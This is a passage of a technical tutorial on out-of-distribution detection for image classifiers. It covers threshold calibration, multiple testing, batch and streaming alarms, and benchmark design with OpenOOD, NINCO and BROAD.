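Calibration on ID images controls false alarms but guarantees nothing about detection, because the proof uses no information about OOD images. A detector that scores images at random can still be calibrated to a 1% false alarm rate, but it will flag only 1% of OOD images. With a score that depends on the image, the detection rate depends on which OOD images arrive. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector missed a much larger share of the scenes in Places365 than of those in LSUN at the same false alarm rate. Karzanov and Detyniecki warn that some OOD images may not look strange enough to be flagged if the score is weak.

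A designer who knows which hazard the alarm must detect can calibrate the rate of missed detections instead of the false-alarm rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets the threshold from the scores of held-out images of the hazard, so that the share of missed fires stays below a chosen level with high probability. This works because new fires resemble the fires in the calibration set. An OOD alarm has no comparable sample, so a threshold that catches 95% of the tuning outliers guarantees 95% detection only for new images from the same source.

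### A guarantee for each class

An average false alarm rate over all ID images can hide large differences between classes. With ten equally common classes, an overall rate of 5% could mean that the alarm rejects half of the dog images and none from the other nine classes. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) plots the scores of a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and shows that a single threshold rejects the ten classes at different rates.

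To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for each class, the detector can compute a separate p-value for each class from that class's calibration images alone. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the alarm should sound only if the p-values for all classes are at most 1%. A dog image can then set off a false alarm only if its p-value for "dog" is at most 1%, which happens at most 1% of the time on average. This rule lowers the detection rate, because an OOD image has to look unusual for every class to set off the alarm.

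Per-class thresholds also need much more data. Keeping the standard deviation at 0.31 percentage points requires 999 calibration images per class, which is 9,990 for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet's thousand classes, most of its 1.2 million training images. The official ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, about 2%, and a 1% threshold would never trigger an alarm.

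Vojíř and colleagues need fewer images because they assume a shape for the distribution. Their detector computes two numbers for each image, a linear classifier's logit and a similarity to the class mean. It fits a two-dimensional bell curve to these pairs for each class, then sets each class's boundary to reject the same share of its curve. Some of their tasks provided 100 examples or fewer. But a 1% threshold depends on the tail of the curve, where a small sample gives little evidence of whether the bell shape fits. If it fits poorly there, the actual rejection rates will differ between classes.

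### When OOD images are rare

When OOD images are rare, nearly all alarms can be false even if the alarm threshold is well calibrated. Suppose that one image in a thousand is OOD, and that the detector catches 90% of OOD images with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 images, it catches 90 of the 100 OOD images but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID images. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

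| False alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Catching more OOD images hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught all 100 OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%, 2.0% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate has to fall, but the table overstates the benefit of lowering it, because it keeps detection at 90% when a higher threshold would also miss more OOD images. Benchmark results can obscure the problem. In a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct at a 5% false alarm rate.

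Sun and Lampert (2018) point out in *KS(conf)* that users typically switch off or ignore a test that annoys them with false alarms.

### Testing many images at once

Screening an archive of 1,000 ID images at the 1% level should produce about ten false alarms. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm by dividing the level by the number of tests. To keep that chance to 5% over 1,000 images, an image must have a p-value of at most 0.005% to be flagged, which requires at least 19,999 calibration images.

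The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among all alarms, counting the share as zero when there are none. For $m$ images and a target rate $q$, it sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$. It then flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. Suppose we test 100 images with a target of 10%, so the limits are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and so on. The five smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.2%, and the rest are much larger. The fourth is below its limit of 0.4% and the fifth is above its limit of 0.5%, so the procedure flags four images. A plain 5% threshold would have flagged the fifth as well.

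Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, every new image gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive in a sense that keeps the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee valid. That guarantee, like the 1% guarantee, holds on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the joint distribution of the p-values to bound the actual share of false alarms among the flagged images, rather than the average share.

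The scarcity of OOD images is still a problem for this procedure. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be below 0.1%. When we test 1,000 images with a target of 10%, the limit for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $k$ times 0.01%, so the procedure flags either at least ten images or none. Flagging a single OOD image on its own, however strange it looks, would require at least 9,999 calibration images.

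### Alarms on batches

A batch alarm tests whether a group of images as a whole looks like the calibration set. A signal too weak to be useful for one image can become clear over a thousand, so batch alarms suit problems such as a faulty camera or a new kind of object that appears often.

One approach combines the p-values of all the images in the batch. Fisher's method is a standard way to do this, but it assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that it fails with conformal p-values, because the calibration set's error affects all of them in the same direction and so does not average out as the batch grows. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate actually has a rate of 20.5%.

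#### KS(conf)

Sun and Lampert's method, KS(conf), applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to softmax confidence:

1. When the system is installed, run the network on ID images that a person has checked, and sort their confidences.
2. For every image in a new batch, compute the share of calibration images with a lower confidence. For ID images, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1.
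3. Find the largest gap between the actual distribution of the shares and the even one.
4. Sound the alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold.

For a batch of $m$ images and a false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is approximately

$$\theta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose that in a batch of ten, seven images have shares of 0.15 or less. Then 70% of the batch lies where we would expect 15%, a gap of 0.55. The exact threshold for ten images at a 1% false-alarm rate is 0.49, so the alarm sounds. For 1,000 images the threshold is 0.051, so a much smaller gap triggers the alarm. The formula treats the calibration distribution as exact, which is reasonable only if the calibration set is much larger than the batch. If the two were the same size, the false-alarm rate would be about 14% instead of 1%.

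Sun and Lampert calibrated five ImageNet networks on 50,000 images. In 10,000 random batches of other ImageNet images, KS(conf) kept to the chosen false alarm rate at every batch size. They then tested it on ten animal classes from Animals with Attributes 2 that ImageNet lacks, and on frames from the video dataset DAVIS. The table gives detection rates for batches of 1,000 images at a 1% false alarm rate, averaged over the networks. The alternatives raise an alarm when the batch's average confidence is too low, or when it is too low or too high.

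| OOD images | KS(conf) | Average too low | Average too low or too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blue whale | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Bobcat | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sheep | 100% | 1% | 65% |
| DAVIS | 100% | 100% | 100% |

KS(conf) detected every batch from all eleven sources. The one-sided test missed the bobcats because the networks gave them higher confidence scores than ordinary ImageNet images. For sheep, the average confidence often stayed close to normal while the distribution of scores changed.

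These batches contained only OOD images, which is an easy case. When Sun and Lampert mixed OOD images with ordinary ones, the proportion of OOD images needed for reliable detection varied with the animal and the network. The alarm applies to the whole batch, so it does not identify which images are OOD. To help a human operator, KS(conf) divides the range of shares into equal intervals and displays ten images from the fullest interval. This selection contained more OOD images than a random one would. Picking the ten least confident images worked very well for bats but was worse than random for blue whales and bobcats.

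#### Permutation tests on distances

KS(conf) needs only one number per image, so a neighbour distance could replace softmax confidence. In *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (2024), Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues combine several scores, including the average distance to the five nearest training images. They take 100 new images and 100 validation images of a known class, and measure how similar the scores are within each group. Then they shuffle the images between the two groups 3,000 times. If few shuffles produce groups as uniform as the real ones, the new images probably differ from the known class.

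On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and microscope images of bacteria, most comparisons between different classes were statistically significant, and comparisons within a class generally were not. The test suits a laboratory sample in which all the cells belong to one strain, but a mixed stream of photographs would differ from any single class even if every picture were in-distribution.

### When ordinary images drift

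The false alarm guarantee holds only while new ID images remain exchangeable with the calibration images. Suppose ID scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. If a dirty lens raises every score by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 9%, and if it raises them by two, the rate rises to 37%, even though the classifier may still label most of these images correctly.

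A change in the mix of images has a similar effect. If the alarm flags 40% of pictures of dogs in snow and 1% of everything else, the overall rate is 1.4% when dogs in snow make up 1% of the stream, and 8.8% when they make up 20% in winter. Per-class thresholds protect against changes in the mix of classes, but not against changes within a class, such as more of the dog pictures being taken in snow.

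Drift also makes ID and OOD images harder to tell apart, which changing the threshold cannot fix. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Their AUROC was more than 20% lower with ID images from ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added blur, noise and other faults, than with ID images from ordinary ImageNet.

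A batch alarm can detect the drift itself. Sun and Lampert simulated camera faults on 100,000 ImageNet images. Their KS(conf) test reliably detected blurred and upside-down images. It missed weak noise on two of the five networks, even with large batches, and it missed mirrored images on all five because mirroring left the networks' confidences unchanged.

#### Alarms on a continuous stream

Testing batches one after another again increases the chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent batches is 63%. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) distinguishes two ways to limit false alarms. A designer can limit the probability of ever raising one, which suits cases where a single false alarm would have serious consequences. If occasional false alarms are acceptable,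 the designer can instead set the average time until one occurs.

Conformal martingales limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The detector starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new image's score will be unusual. If the image scores higher than a share $r$ of the references, a simple bet multiplies the stake by $1+(r-0.5)$. For ID images, $r$ averages 0.5, so the expected stake stays at 1 and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm level of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If a drift puts every new image at $r=0.8$, the stake grows by 30% per image and passes 20 after 12 images. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the alarm level is 100, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains.

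The bets are not exactly fair if the detector compares every image with the same finite reference set. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) subtract an allowance for the reference set's error from every bet. With 1,000 references and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.043, so the stake can grow steadily only if the average $r$ differs from 0.5 by more than that. Subtracting the allowance can use up much of the stake during a long ordinary period, so they divide the stake among many bettors who start at different times.

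The method was tested on a stream of 8,000 clean ImageNet pictures followed by heavily corrupted ones, using 1,000 references and the uncertainty of the classifier's output as the score. The median delay before the alarm was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. Neighbour distances could also serve as the score, but the experiment does not show how quickly they would trigger the alarm.

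In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) avoid the allowance by computing the exact effect of reusing the calibration set. With nine calibration scores, a new score can fall into any of ten gaps, each with probability 1/10. If the first new score lands above all nine, the next lands there with probability 2/11, because the first is evidence that the top gap is wide. Setting the odds to match these probabilities makes the bets fair on average over calibration sets. They also prove a limit on detection for a fixed calibration set size, which applies to every method that assumes no particular score distribution.

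All these guarantees assume that ordinary images are independent draws or at least exchangeable, which may not hold for real streams. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran a conformal martingale on real forecasting data without any added fault. At the 5% level, the alarm sounded in all 135 runs, compared with at most one of 60 on artificial exchangeable data. Their data were not images, but consecutive camera frames also resemble one another and change regularly with daylight. A designer should therefore first run the alarm on long recordings of normal operation and count how often it sounds.

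Recalibrating on recent images can restore the false alarm rate after drift, but only if someone checks that these images are ID. Any OOD images among them would raise the threshold, and the detector would then accept more images like them.

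## Testing the alarm on held-out out-of-distribution images

Calibration sets how often the alarm sounds on ordinary images. To find out how many out-of-distribution images it catches, the designer has to test it on some. The result depends on which images are in the test and whether the designer used similar ones to choose the detector's settings.

### Why tuning and testing need different outliers

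Suppose a designer is choosing between three settings of a detector, each with a threshold that gives 5% false alarms. These are invented detection rates:

| Setting | Textures | House numbers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 80% | 72% |

A designer who tunes on textures will pick A. If the test also uses textures, the detector seems to catch 95% of OOD images, although it catches only 45% of the house numbers and scenes. Saving half of the textures for the test stops the designer from fitting the detector to individual pictures, but it doesn't fix this problem because both halves have the same look.

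Early papers often tuned their detectors on one part of an OOD dataset and tested them on another. Cottier (2020) names two examples in *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection*. One is the paper that introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before computing the softmax confidence. The other is the 2017 work on confidence-calibrated classifiers.

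Zhang and colleagues make the same complaint about the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which learns from OOD examples how much weight to give each layer. In its original test on house numbers, the detector had an FPR95 of 3.6%, which implies an AUROC of at least 92%. Yahiaoui and colleagues list results from a later benchmark with stricter rules, where a multi-layer version had an AUROC of only 67% on house numbers but 99% on handwritten digits. The two tests also used different networks, so tuning may explain only part of the drop on house numbers.

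### OD-test: three datasets instead of two

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a test that forces the tuning outliers and the test outliers apart. Their procedure, OD-test, works as follows:

1. Choose a source dataset to serve as in-distribution, and split it into training, validation and test parts. Train whatever the detector needs on the training part.
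2. Choose a second dataset as the tuning outliers. Use it with the validation part to set the detector's threshold and other settings.
3. Mix the source's test part with an equal number of images from a third dataset, and measure how often the detector classifies them correctly as ID or OOD.
4. Repeat step 3 with every other compatible dataset in the third role.
5. Return to step 2 with different tuning outliers. At the end, average all the results.

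Guessing scores 50% because the two groups are the same size. Shafaei and colleagues removed any classes that two datasets had in common, such as the nine that CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet share. They used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, which made 308 combinations for each method.

Their clearest finding came from an ordinary network that they trained to tell the source dataset from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, including on validation images, so a test with only those two would have made the problem look solved. On a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68%.

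The best method, ODIN, averaged below 80%. A more accurate image classifier did not give a better detector on average. Nearest-neighbour distance on raw pixels matched or beat the other methods on small, simple images, but its performance fell towards chance on larger and more varied ones. Shafaei and colleagues suggested that a learned feature space might fix this, and the k-NN detector of Sun and colleagues later measured distance in the classifier's own features.

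OD-test uses outliers to choose the threshold, whereas the quantile rule needs only calibration images. Under the quantile rule, the second dataset is still used to choose other settings, such as the number of neighbours or the layers to monitor, so the third dataset is still necessary.

### The OpenOOD protocol

OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, fixes the datasets and the networks so that results from different papers are comparable.

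| ID images | Tuning outliers | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | CIFAR-100, other Tiny ImageNet classes | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10, other Tiny ImageNet classes | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, or 200 of its classes | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, rest of OpenImage-O |

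SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO is a smaller collection that people checked by hand, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs from the web.

For each detector, the benchmark's program tries a list of settings on the tuning outliers and some ID validation images, then keeps the setting with the highest AUROC for the final test. All detectors that work on a finished classifier use the same networks. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class version of ImageNet (ImageNet-200), these are 18-layer networks from three separate training runs, so the benchmark can measure how much results vary between runs. For the full ImageNet, it uses one public 50-layer network.

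Much of the work went into removing shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out two popular test sets of resized images, because resizing had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial. Some methods train on OOD images, and in the first version of OpenOOD the classes in those training images overlapped with the test classes, so these methods could treat detection as ordinary classification.

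The OpenImage-O test still has a leak because, like the Tiny ImageNet test, it draws images from the same collection as the tuning outliers. Good results on these two tests are therefore weaker evidence than good results on the others.

OpenOOD also partly addresses Dietterich's objection that two datasets differ in more than content. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same older collection, so their pictures have nearly the same look. A stricter test is to withhold some classes of a single dataset, as Henzinger and colleagues did for their box monitor. Cottier points out that withholding each class in turn requires training a new network each time, which is impractical with hundreds of classes.

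### How the detector families compare

Yahiaoui and colleagues ran their box detector on the OpenOOD networks and listed its results beside the benchmark's published results for other methods. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the standard deviation over three training runs where available.

GEN uses only the classifier's outputs and gives an image a high score when the softmax probabilities are spread over several classes. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the training data from the distance to the class mean. "Boxes" is the violation count from Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, and "weighted boxes" is its probability-weighted version.

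| Test | GEN | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Boxes | Weighted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.2 ± 0.3 | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 84.2 ± 2.4 | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 91.4 ± 0.7 | 93.0 ± 0.1 | 89.7 ± 1.4 | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 81.3 ± 0.1 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.1 | 80.2 ± 0.1 | 77.5 ± 0.1 | 80.0 ± 0.1 |
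| CIFAR-100, far | 79.7 ± 0.8 | 82.4 ± 0.2 | 69.4 ± 1.4 | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 88.0 ± 0.7 | 88.7 ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.7 ± 0.1 | 81.6 ± 0.2 | 61.9 ± 0.5 | 82.6 ± 0.3 | 79.9 ± 0.1 | 83.6 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 91.5 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet, near | 76.9 | 71.1 | 55.4 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet, far | 89.8 | 90.2 | 74.3 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 95.1 |

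Weighted boxes score highest in this table on far-OOD images for every dataset. They beat k-NN by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 6.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on ImageNet-200, all much larger than the variation between training runs.

No family leads on every dataset for near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, k-NN and the boxes are level, and both beat GEN by more than two points. On CIFAR-100, GEN leads k-NN by 1.1 points, a small but clear margin because the runs differ so little. On ImageNet-200, GEN and weighted boxes are too close to separate. On the full ImageNet, weighted boxes lead relative Mahalanobis by 1.6 points, but the comparison uses a single network, so it can't show whether retraining would reverse the order.

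Weighted boxes use the classifier's probabilities, so they are not a purely geometric method. Unweighted boxes and k-NN both perform worse than GEN on near-OOD images for every dataset except CIFAR-10. A designer who mainly expects unfamiliar but similar-looking objects may therefore gain nothing from adding either one to a classifier with many classes.

Plain Mahalanobis distance comes last in every row, but the detectors' ranking depends partly on the network. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, Mahalanobis distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 79.0% for ImageNet, compared with 76.3% for GEN and 74.1% for k-NN. Unweighted boxes reached 82.0%.

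The averages also combine very different sources. For the CIFAR-100 networks, weighted boxes beat k-NN by about nine points on Textures and eight on house numbers. On the scenes in Places365, relative Mahalanobis beat both, with 83.4% against 81.5% for weighted boxes. On MNIST, the AUROC of weighted boxes varied by 3.3 points between runs, so part of their 5.6-point lead over k-NN could be luck. Yahiaoui and colleagues also compared versions of their method on these same test sets, which the standard deviations don't account for.

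SCALE, the activation-rescaling method, outperformed every other method in the table on the full ImageNet, with 81.4% on near-OOD images and 96.5% on far-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than GEN on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no method is best on every dataset.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Weighted boxes, for example, would have to flag 66% of ordinary ImageNet images to catch 95% of ImageNet's near-OOD images.

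### When "OOD" images show training classes

The OOD labels in a test set can also be wrong. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as OOD for ImageNet. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background.

| Collection | Images showing an ImageNet class |
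|---|---|
| Places (50 categories from Places365) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from categories that duplicate an ImageNet class under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others happen to contain something from a training class. Pictures of a table knife may include a plate, and images in the "striped" category of Textures often show a zebra.

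Contamination puts a ceiling on the score of a perfect detector. Suppose that a detector always ranks truly OOD images above ID ones, and treats a picture of a training class like any other ID image. On SSB-hard, it would win every comparison for 58.4% of the images and half of the comparisons for the other 41.6%. Its AUROC would be

$$0.584\times 1+0.416\times 0.5=0.792.$$

The highest AUROC that Yahiaoui and colleagues list on SSB-hard for the 50-layer ImageNet network is 73.9%, which looks poor against 100% but much better against 79%. SSB-hard also accounts for most of k-NN's bad near-OOD result on ImageNet. k-NN is 9.4 points behind GEN on SSB-hard but only 2.1 points behind on NINCO. The contamination may not fully explain this difference, since SSB-hard and NINCO also contain different classes.

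On Textures, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 87%, or 90% with four overlapping categories removed. Yet k-NN reached 97%, which is possible only if it gave high scores to many pictures that do show a training class. It was probably responding to their unusual look. The benchmark counts these alarms as successes, although they are false alarms under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition.

Contamination can also make the better of two classifiers score worse. One photograph in the Places collection shows a desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, so the softmax detector accepted the image and the benchmark counted a miss. An older network recognised nothing, and its low confidence counted as a correct detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from the Species sample, the transformer's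 miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance, which also widened the gap between the two detectors.

#### NINCO

To get a clean test, Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of the possible ImageNet classes, and discarded anything ambiguous. For instance, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's orangutan class could cover them. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

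The detector with the lowest average miss rate on NINCO was a Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it still missed most images in several classes:

| OOD class | Images missed | ImageNet class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
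| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

An average over 64 classes would hide these failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately. They also supply 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey pictures, which a camera fault could produce. A detector fails a set if it misses more than 10% of the images in it. The Mahalanobis score passed the black, white and grey tests on the transformer above, but on a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it missed all of these images. Detectors that did well on photographs often failed several of the 17 easy tests.

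### Testing several kinds of shift together

NINCO and OpenOOD test mainly for new classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader benchmark, BROAD, assembled from 12 datasets, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. It covers five kinds of image: images of new classes, images with small changes designed to fool the classifier, computer-generated pictures, photographs with added faults such as blur or snow, and photographs that show at least two ImageNet classes.

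They tested 17 existing scores, and each did poorly on at least one kind. The table gives AUROCs for three scores on a vision transformer and for one of those scores on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

| Kind of image | Softmax confidence, transformer | Mahalanobis, last layer, transformer | Mahalanobis, all layers, transformer | Mahalanobis, last layer, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
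| New classes | 90.6% | 97.4% | 89.2% | 72.3% |
| Attacks | 58.5% | 74.8% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Computer-generated | 64.8% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 55.4% |
| Added faults | 78.6% | 83.3% | 95.6% | 75.2% |
| Several classes | 71.9% | 63.4% | 26.1% | 38.9% |
| Average | 72.9% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 62.2% |

Averaging the Mahalanobis distances from all layers worked very well on blurred and noisy photographs. It did much worse than guessing on photographs with several classes, ranking them as more ordinary than single-class images in 74% of comparisons. Of the 17 scores tested, the distance from the last layer alone had the best average on the transformer but the third worst on ResNet-50.

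Guille-Escuret and colleagues then fitted a mixture of ten bell curves to the joint values of several scores on ordinary images. This combination can flag an image when its scores disagree in an unusual way, even if no single score is extreme. It raised the average AUROC to 84.4% on the transformer and 73.9% on ResNet-50. The best version for the transformer uses eight scores and needs many times the classifier's computation. A faster version with five scores added at most 25% to the classifier's computation and still reached 82.7%. BROAD did not include k-NN or box detectors, so it is unknown which of these kinds of shift they detect poorly.

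Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a correct alarm. BROAD counts an alarm on a blurred photograph of a dog as a success. In one version of OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues treat such a photograph as in-distribution and count the alarm as an error. Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition of OOD also excludes images that contain two training classes. Designers have to decide which of these images they want the alarm to catch before they can interpret results on either benchmark.

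### How far to trust a detection rate

Suppose that the alarm catches all 300 test images from one source. If its true miss rate for that source is $p$, the probability of a perfect result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This probability falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%.$$

The miss rate is therefore at most 1%, with 95% confidence. When no images are missed, the limit is about three divided by the number of images, so 100 images give a limit of 3% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

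The limit applies only to further images from the same source, so a perfect result on 300 images of house numbers doesn't show how well the alarm would detect fur seals. The limit also holds only if the 300 images are independent. Consecutive video frames of one truck may provide little more evidence than a single photograph.

The difference between sources usually matters more than the number of images. If a test has $K$ sources with $m$ images each, the standard error of the average detection rate is

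$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{v}{Km}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true detection rates between sources and $v$ is the average variance of a single result within a source. Only the term with $v$ shrinks when the designer adds images from the same sources. Suppose the detection rate averages 80% and varies by 15 percentage points between sources, which makes $v$ about 0.14.

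| Sources | Images per source | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 8.7 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2.8 points |

Using a hundred times as many images from three sources barely reduces the error, but using thirty sources reduces it by two thirds, even with a tenth of the images.

The calculation for a perfect result also applies to whole sources. If a detector does well on all five sources in a test, it could still fail on up to 45% of the sources it might meet. If it does well on all 64, the limit is 4.6%. Both limits assume that the test sources are a random sample of those the detector will meet. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw such a sample, and they deliberately chose difficult classes for NINCO. More sources are still better, especially if they differ in the ways that future images might.

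Comparing two detectors on the same images takes less data than measuring each one separately, because the comparison depends only on the images where they disagree. Suppose one detector misses 30 of 300 images and another misses 24, with 18 misses in common. That leaves 12 images that only the first misses and 6 that only the second misses. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 24% of the time, so the result gives little reason to prefer the second.

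### A procedure for checking an alarm

Public software can run many of the published detectors. OpenOOD's code is open, and Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier (2026) describe a newer library, *pytorch-ood*. The designer still has to choose the images and keep the steps in order:

1. Write down which images should set off the alarm. Say whether the list includes blurred photographs, several known objects in one picture, and known objects in the background.
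2. Fix the classifier, the reference set, the detector's settings and the threshold. Any tuning outliers must come from different sources than the test images.
3. Run the alarm on new ID images that played no part in training, the reference set or calibration. Report the false alarm rate, overall and for each class, with the number of images.
4. Run it on each OOD source separately. Report every detection rate with its number of images, and give the lowest rate as well as the average. Include plain black, white and grey pictures.
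5. Look at the images that the alarm missed and show them in the report. Some will turn out to contain a training class. Remove these only after checking the caught images in the same way, because cleaning the misses alone would raise the detection rate artificially.
6. If the results lead to any change in the detector, treat the OOD images from this test as tuning outliers from then on, and find new sources for the next test.

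## Whether distance in feature space measures unfamiliarity

Every detector that compares a new image with stored features, whether by neighbour distance, hull, box or cone, relies on three premises:

1. Images of unfamiliar things have feature vectors far from the reference features.
2. Images of familiar things have feature vectors close to the reference features.
3. The far images are the ones that the classifier gets wrong.

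Training a classifier does not guarantee that distance in feature space measures unfamiliarity. It rewards the network for correctly labeling images of its own classes, regardless of where other images end up in feature space.

### New objects among the training features

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from trucks. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each picture: how furry the object is, how long its snout is, and how bright the picture is.

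| Image | Fur | Snout length | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reference truck | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| New dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New cat, photographed at night | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Fur alone separates the two classes, so the network can discard the other two numbers without losing accuracy. The dog is 0.6 units from the reference cat in the original description, but both have a fur value of 0.9, so the distance between their features is zero. Every hull or box that contains the cat's feature also contains the dog's, no matter how many reference cats are added. Any score computed from this feature is the same for both animals.

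*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse as a network mapping OOD images to regions of feature space where ID images lie. Test accuracy does not reveal this collapse. In a toy problem from *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) with two crescents of points, networks with collapsed and uncollapsed features classified equally well.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an 18-layer network on only the photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

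This is an extreme case, because a network needs few distinctions to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart. A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes has to keep the features that separate cats from dogs, and may need them to classify other animals too. Nearest-neighbour distance did much better on the OpenOOD networks, which are trained on all ten classes.

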